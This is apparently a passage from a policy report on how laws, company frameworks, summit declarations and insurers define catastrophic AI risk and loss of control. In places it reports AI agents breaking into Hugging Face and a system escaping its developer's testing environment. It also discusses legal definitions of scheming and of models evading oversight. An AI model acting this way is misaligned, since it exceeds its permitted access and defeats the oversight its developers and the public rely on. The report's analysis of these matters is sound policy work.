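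Keeping two documents lets a company aim its own policy at the dangers it considers worst, without matching each phrase to a statute, and tell readers which definition it is using. But SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so promises that appear only in the other document may be harder to enforce. In OpenAI's case, the older document contains the more specific promises.

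### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, before it published its separate legal document, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported for Fortune that the case could have become the first test of the law.

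The disputed safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, here meaning a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that a model rated High for cybersecurity needs these safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

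The framework's wording partly supports each side. Its column of safeguards for a High cybersecurity model requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without any condition about autonomy, which favors the Midas Project. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, comes from the neighboring column, which describes the danger. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the safeguard exists to address that danger, so it makes sense to require it only when the danger is present. But a reader who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised would naturally look in the safeguards column. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous.

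The Midas Project's claim is also difficult to support because the safeguard in that column applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, while the group's complaint, as Nolan describes it, concerned a failure to act before deployment in general. To prove a breach of that safeguard, someone would have to show how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, which outsiders can't easily find out.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has treated other models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The same caution here would have meant adding the safeguards.

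SB 53 does not explain how to interpret an ambiguous framework. It protects reasonable statements that a company makes in good faith about its framework, but has no similar protection for failing to follow the framework. If OpenAI was honestly confused about the wording, it might therefore have a defense against a charge of misleading the public but still face a charge of noncompliance. A court might apply the contract-law rule that ambiguous wording is interpreted against whoever drafted it, although a safety framework isn't a contract.

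The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He argued that a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

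A company can also reduce the risk of such accusations by promising less. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes its middle cybersecurity tier in much the same way as the High level, but attaches no particular safeguards to it. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that match a model's capabilities and how the company releases it. A group making the same complaint about a new model would have to prove that these measures were inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that a specific safeguard was missing. It could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about its Preparedness Framework, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

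## Catastrophic risk in US federal policy and draft federal laws

A federal law could displace the state definitions that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their compliance documents to satisfy. Congress has not passed one, but its members have drafted several, which differ on what counts as a catastrophe and who may act to prevent it. There is a good case for settling those questions federally, because companies sell AI models across state lines and pathogens can spread from one state to another. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wants states to keep writing AI rules, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

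### From dual-use models to voluntary reviews

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It did not define a catastrophe. It defined a "dual-use foundation model", which had at least tens of billions of weights, could work in many contexts, and performed well (or would after easy changes) at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

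- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The third example added loss of control to the definition in Biden's order, but as an ability of the model, so a model could qualify while its engineers still fully controlled it. It could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Hacker and colleagues argue that near-perfect guardrails should exempt a model from the EU's strictest rules, but Biden's earlier order allowed no such exemption from its definition.

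Developers of these models had to report their training activities and safety test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical standard, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The states did not adopt the lower threshold, so a biological model trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations was subject to the federal order but is outside all three state laws.

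Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 used the term "frontier AI model" for a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks. This is a relative test, like the EU's "high-impact capabilities". The memorandum set no casualty figure, but it asked government testers to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other dangerous models.

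President Donald Trump ended the reporting duty on January 20, 2025, by revoking Executive Order 14110. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for evaluations of the "national security risks" of frontier models, chiefly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but does not define catastrophic risk or loss of control. It treats control as an engineering problem and recommends that the government fund research because developers understand their systems poorly, which makes the systems hard to rely on in defense.

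In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls "AI security". The order establishes voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relies on a FedScoop report. Definitions matter less when reviews are voluntary, because a company that dislikes what a definition covers can decline to take part.

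Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three without anyone deciding what counts as a catastrophe. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed its own controls would be using the company's definition.

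### Bills without a harm threshold

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make loss of control a separate legal category. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would create a federal program to evaluate the most advanced systems before release.

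The U.S. Senate bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes a "loss-of-control scenario", a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties. None of these items has a casualty or dollar threshold, so losing control of a system counts even if nobody is hurt. The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who design or operate it.

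Stix and colleagues read the bill's definition of loss of control as covering any system that acts contrary to its instructions. On that reading, an agent that deletes a test database against orders would count. If testers had to estimate how likely such incidents were, they would answer "very likely" for almost every system, which would not help anyone tell a careless agent from a dangerous one. The definition could be made useful, without requiring casualties, by requiring that people be unable to stop the system.

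The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also covers AI systems based on what they can do. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The bill's reach depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion. If unauthorized entry alone were enough, superintelligence would already exist, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the bill would ban models that companies now sell.

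### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts from the one in California's SB 53, repeating that law's harm thresholds, its "foreseeable and material risk" wording and its single-incident rule.

The FRONTIER Act counts any help with weapons "that is not publicly available", whereas California requires "expert-level" help. An unpublished shortcut could therefore qualify under the federal bill even if it took no expertise to explain. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list. This would cover a criminal gang using a model to develop a computer worm, a case that California dropped while drafting SB 53, if the foreseeable damage were large enough.

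Unlike SB 53, the bill also sets a standard for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Risk mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to make this judgment.

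If the developer of the model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 5,000 deaths expects it to speed up a drug that will save 500 lives, the model easily passes the bill's test. The bill does not limit benefits to lives saved, so a forecast of faster economic growth could justify a much larger danger, and the developer has an incentive to make that forecast optimistic. Even so, outside evaluators can apply and dispute a stated test, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice each developer chooses its own criteria.

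The FRONTIER Act is better suited than California's SB 53 to young companies that spend heavily before they sell much. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's apply to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The FRONTIER Act's handling of compute is weaker because regulators could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

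The bill would require companies to report incidents well short of a catastrophe. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control of such model", even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan when the bill came out, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill does not define loss of control, so companies would have to decide whether a brief lapse counts.

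### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger left no time to give one. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could consider only constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

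The trigger for these provisions is less demanding than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the harm. It would therefore cover any model that now carries a foreseeable and material danger to more than 50 people, even if the deaths could be years away. A judge would probably resist this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. It would be simpler to require that the harm itself be close.

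Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe would therefore limit officials as well as companies. Officials who feared 60 deaths would have to follow the act's deadlines and hearings, while those who feared 40 could use any other power they had. The government has already acted without such a law, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

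Anthropic's draft bill goes further in restraining the government. The company confirmed on October 16, 2026 that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. As CNA describes the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. That list is shorter than California's and would not cover a nerve agent that a chemist made with a model's help, or murder or theft by an unsupervised model.

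Commerce officials would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the department, as Business Today also reports. If an evaluator found on a Monday that a model was helping people make a pathogen, the model could still be running on Friday while lawyers prepared the case, although a judge can act within hours when the evidence is clear. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards.

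A judge is a useful check on a secretary who might use a safety power to punish a company for other reasons. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before the forced suspension. But a judge would know less about pathogens than the Commerce Department's specialists, and wrongly letting a model run could do far more harm than wrongly keeping it offline for six weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would give the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments" of the most powerful models.

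Senate negotiators discussed a third arrangement in September 2026. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, an obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that one option would let the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

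Under a duty of care, the definition of catastrophe would determine what a company must try to prevent, whereas in SB 53 it mostly determines what a company must disclose. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not check which harms the duty covered. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, spoke of biological and nuclear threats, which suggests a narrower list than California's. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

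| Text | What triggers it | Harm threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A dangerous ability | "Serious risk", no figure | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An advanced system that is due for release | None in the incident list | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A set of abilities | None reported | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Not passed, and Trahan is rewriting it |
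| Senate draft | Catastrophic risk | No text published | Talks had stalled by late September |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from a short list of causes | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Lawmakers have had it since October |

Every unpassed bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators might not introduce their bill before the November elections. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, which gives Trahan's bill better prospects than the Senate draft. But President Trump can still veto it, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

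### What federal preemption would do to the state definitions

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The technology industry argues for it on the grounds that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, worries that states will adopt different definitions of AI products. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument for uniform rules is currently weak for catastrophic risk, since California, New York and Illinois already define the term in almost the same words.

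The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The administration lobbied against particular bills as well. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's proposal in Utah, which used the 10^26 threshold, died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State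 AI* (2026).

Only an act of Congress could clearly displace the state definitions. A House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have restricted state laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act followed a few weeks later with a narrower restriction on state laws and no time limit.

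That clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. California could argue that its duties are not new because SB 53 came first. The word "enforce" weighs against that argument, and so does the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the clause's targets. The state definitions would remain law, but with few duties attached. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas the clause covers.

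The clause would leave states some room to regulate smaller dangers. For disclosures and audits, it refers to "catastrophic risks", which the bill limits to frontier models and to harm above its thresholds. A state could argue that it could still require disclosures about a danger to 20 people, or about a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A developer would answer that the clause refers to any "AI model". For incident reporting, the clause has no such limit and covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, so a state could lose the power to require a report about a small model that the federal act doesn't cover.

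Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19, 2026, she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may proceed without him. The new version would also add audits and disclosures for AI that helps build its own successors.

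Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, and definitions of catastrophe are hard to rank. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 20 casualties but still excluded a model's help with a cyberattack that a person directs. Its law would cover smaller disasters than the FRONTIER Act but fewer kinds of attack. A court could keep the stricter version of each clause, but companies would then face a definition that no legislature had written.

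## Catastrophic harm in international AI declarations

A federal law would apply only in the United States, but a pathogen or an escaped model could cross any border. Governments have responded together mainly through declarations at AI summits since 2023. Diplomats can finish a declaration in months, while a treaty often takes years, and governments that would not accept each other's laws can sign the same declaration. The United States and China both signed the first summit's declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm. They also endorsed the February 2026 declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

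### From Bletchley to New Delhi

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed by representatives of 28 countries and the EU in November 2023, describes "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It attributes this potential harm to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation.

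The Bletchley Declaration gives no casualty figure and does not define "catastrophic". It treats a failure of control as a possible cause of harm, as California's SB 53 later did. Its definition of "frontier" AI is broader than those in the state laws, which cover only general-purpose models. The declaration's definition also includes narrow systems with dangerous abilities, so a model trained only on DNA sequences could count. To qualify, a model must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, almost every leading model since then qualifies and always will, whereas the group of models that meets the EU AI Act's definition changes as the technology advances. No duty depends on the meaning of "today", so nobody has had to settle it.

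Much of the Bletchley Declaration's value lay in its range of signatories, which included China, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. This range seems to support the view of Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, that there was an international consensus that future systems could do catastrophic harm if developers do not make safety a priority. However, the signatories agreed only that a catastrophe was possible and did not define what would count as one.

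Governments came closest to defining catastrophic harm in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul Declaration, signed by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, has no term for the worst harm. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed statement about "severe risks", which the Australian government published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). One of the ministers' two examples is a model that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other, which does not require anyone to be hurt, is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

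The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 covers what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations", so a dangerous ability would count even if the developer had put filters around it. President Biden's 2023 executive order took the same approach. The statement's examples do not include cyberattacks, which the Bletchley Declaration had included, but the list is not exhaustive.

The countries also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds.

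The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds, has no term for the worst harm, and does not mention loss of control. Business Standard (2025) reported that its themes were the diversity of the AI ecosystem, an ethical and rights-based approach, and help for developing countries. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The United States objected that regulation could slow innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United Kingdom objected that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

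Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "control", but "voluntary" appears ten times. One sentence seems to echo the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

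| Text | Term for the worst harm | Loss of control | Signatories | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China (New Zealand joined in 2024) | No known refusals |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | None | No | 10 countries and the EU | China did not sign |
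| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Yes, as evading "human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | The US and the UK refused |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | No | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, the UK, China and Russia | No known refusals |

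### Intolerable risk, as each company defines it

At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu.ai. Others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a framework must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

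The wording does not specify who deems a risk intolerable. The law firm Freshfields's summary assigns that judgment to the company, describing intolerable risks as those "deemed by it". Tech Monitor also reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds.

Letting each company set its own threshold greatly weakens the promise to stop. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and either model could save a trained chemist three weeks in making a nerve agent. One company has set its threshold at any significant help to chemists, and the other at help that lets a beginner do the whole job. The first company has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release the same abilities without safeguards, and both have kept their commitments. Compliance therefore shows that a company follows its own rule, but not that the rule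 is good, and the less cautious company gains an advantage.

There was a case for letting companies choose their own thresholds, because in 2024 governments might have had to guess at a shared one. The commitments also limit a company's discretion somewhat. It has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should also be clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them, which rules out the vaguest wording.

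Several people who welcomed the commitments wanted more. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, founder of the AI testing organization METR, called it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" for dangerous development. Under the commitments, each of the sixteen companies sets its own. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wrote that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Yoshua Bengio thought that the companies' promise would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

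A company can also change its own limits, because the commitments allow its approach to "evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, and it published its reasons, so it can argue that it followed the procedure. A critic could answer that a company may change how it keeps the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks, but may not abandon the promise. The commitments give nobody the authority to settle this disagreement.

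### What a declaration can do in law

The summit texts are political promises, unlike treaties, which bind the states that consent to them. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted to endorse the Paris statement, and classifies the statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. No court can enforce such a text, and a government that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Developers have no duties under it either. The Bletchley signatories only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

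The Seoul ministers referred to binding law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. But those treaties are about weapons and contain no rule on how much a chatbot may explain to a chemist, so each government still has to decide that for itself.

The summit texts do not cover military AI. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a note limiting the Paris statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley phrase about catastrophic harm would therefore not have been written with, for example, an autonomous weapon killing thousands of people in mind.

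Still, declarations can lead to legal obligations. Leaders at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose definition of loss of control other researchers now build on. At Seoul in 2024, companies made an unenforceable promise to adopt safety frameworks. Within two years, California law required such frameworks of large developers, which made the promise partly enforceable, though companies still chose their own capability thresholds.

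### Retreat from safety, or a wider agenda

Observers disagree about what the changes after Seoul mean, and some see governments backing away from safety. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the New Delhi Declaration was too generic to protect the public, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. AI companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these concerned data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). The American endorsement also supports this view. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but his government could still endorse the declaration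 because it contained no commitments.

Others think the summits have become more useful by addressing more countries' concerns. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The Australian government, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), presented the Paris statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. Many governments are more worried about being shut out of the technology than about an escaped model. Fortune reported hopes that the summit would stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. The Bletchley signatories had already promised to help bridge the digital divide.

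A wider agenda explains Paris better than it explains New Delhi, where governments removed the subject of severe risks. They could have kept a sentence about it next to the passages on skills and energy, as the Seoul ministers had done. The phrase "theoretical hazards" is also harder to defend now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the summit.

But the retreat from language about catastrophic harm was mostly confined to the declarations. In the same period, three American states passed laws with numerical definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU began enforcing its rules on systemic risk. The change matters most for countries without such laws, because the summit declarations were the main place their governments had recognized the danger.

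### The US-China dialogue

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese government's announcement refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical.

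The difference probably matters little between the two governments, since both evidently mean the same technology. It is more likely to confuse people who compare American documents. In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the word refers to systems with particular dangerous abilities, but the White House also uses it for ordinary chatbots. Someone who read "SI incidents" in the bill's sense would think the channel was for a few extreme cases.

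VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that neither the US nor China had explained what counts as an "incident" for their planned AI channel, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computer resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

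Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese health database during a test and damages nothing. Triolo's trigger would require Washington to tell Beijing, while Chan's probably would not. Domestic lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether a company must report losing control of a model even if no one has been hurt.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents before it could pass on a warning. The United States has no such federal requirement.

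In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The summits had not covered military uses of AI.

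However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's account is ambiguous because the part about human involvement covers any decision, while the ban on autonomy covers only major actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader and looser account, in which Xi urged the two countries to work together to ensure that "AI remains under human control". Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, neither version specifies what people must be able to do to be in control. Without a shared text, outsiders can't tell which version the two leaders accepted, or whether a drone that picks its own minor targets would breach it.

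## How large a harm must be, compared with insurance, disaster law and national risk registers

The summit declarations set no minimum size for a catastrophic harm, and the three American states chose 50 casualties and $1 billion without explaining why. Insurers, emergency planners and nuclear regulators have set such thresholds for much longer. Theirs range from five people dead or in hospital to more than 1,000 dead, and from $5 million to tens of billions of pounds, mostly because they serve different purposes.

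### Insurance

American insurers rely on Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, to identify catastrophes. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, the unit gives an event a catastrophe number when it expects more than $25 million in insured damage in the United States and a significant number of affected policyholders and insurers. Verisk's product page still gives the $25 million figure. Insurers use the label to set money aside for claims and to send people to inspect damage. The label imposes no duty on whoever caused the damage, so a low threshold does little harm.

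PCS sets a far higher threshold in some other markets, at $2 billion in Japan and $2.5 billion in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. A $1 billion storm that counts as a catastrophe in the United States would not count in Japan. The thresholds probably differ because PCS can measure losses more easily in the United States, where it tries to collect data from insurers that together write at least 70 percent of the premiums in each affected state. In Asia it polls a panel of 15 to 20 companies and then makes what it calls a subjective judgment.

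A threshold based only on insured losses can miss events that kill many people. PCS considered the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, but did not designate them a catastrophe because the insured losses would not have reached $25 million. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because either casualties or financial damage can meet its threshold.

PCS requires at least $250 million in insured losses for a cyber catastrophe. It counts accidents as well as attacks, and it treats separate acts as one event if they share a common source, cause, scenario or mechanism. Carrier Management (2024) reported that PCS had classified the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a cyber catastrophe. In that outage, a security company's faulty software update crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and government offices.

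The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, has separate thresholds for recognizing an event and for paying out. The treasury secretary decides whether to certify an attack as an act of terrorism, but can't do so under the US Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute* if property and casualty insurance losses are $5 million or less. The government starts sharing the cost only when the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year.

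Thresholds are also copied from existing laws. Claims Journal (2005) reported that PCS had chosen a $5 million threshold for terrorism in the United States, a fifth of its usual threshold, to match the federal act. New York and Illinois likewise copied California's numbers.

### Disaster and nuclear law

Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" for emergency planners without using any numbers. *6 USC 701*, as published on OpenJurist, applies the term to any natural or man-made disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" that severely affects an area's population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions. A later part of the US Code on global catastrophic risk contains a nearly identical definition.

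This would be a poor basis for a fine, since honest people could disagree about whether 60 injuries are "extraordinary". It works better for planning, because if an official at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reads the term too broadly, the agency spends money preparing for a larger disaster than the one that happens, but nobody is punished.

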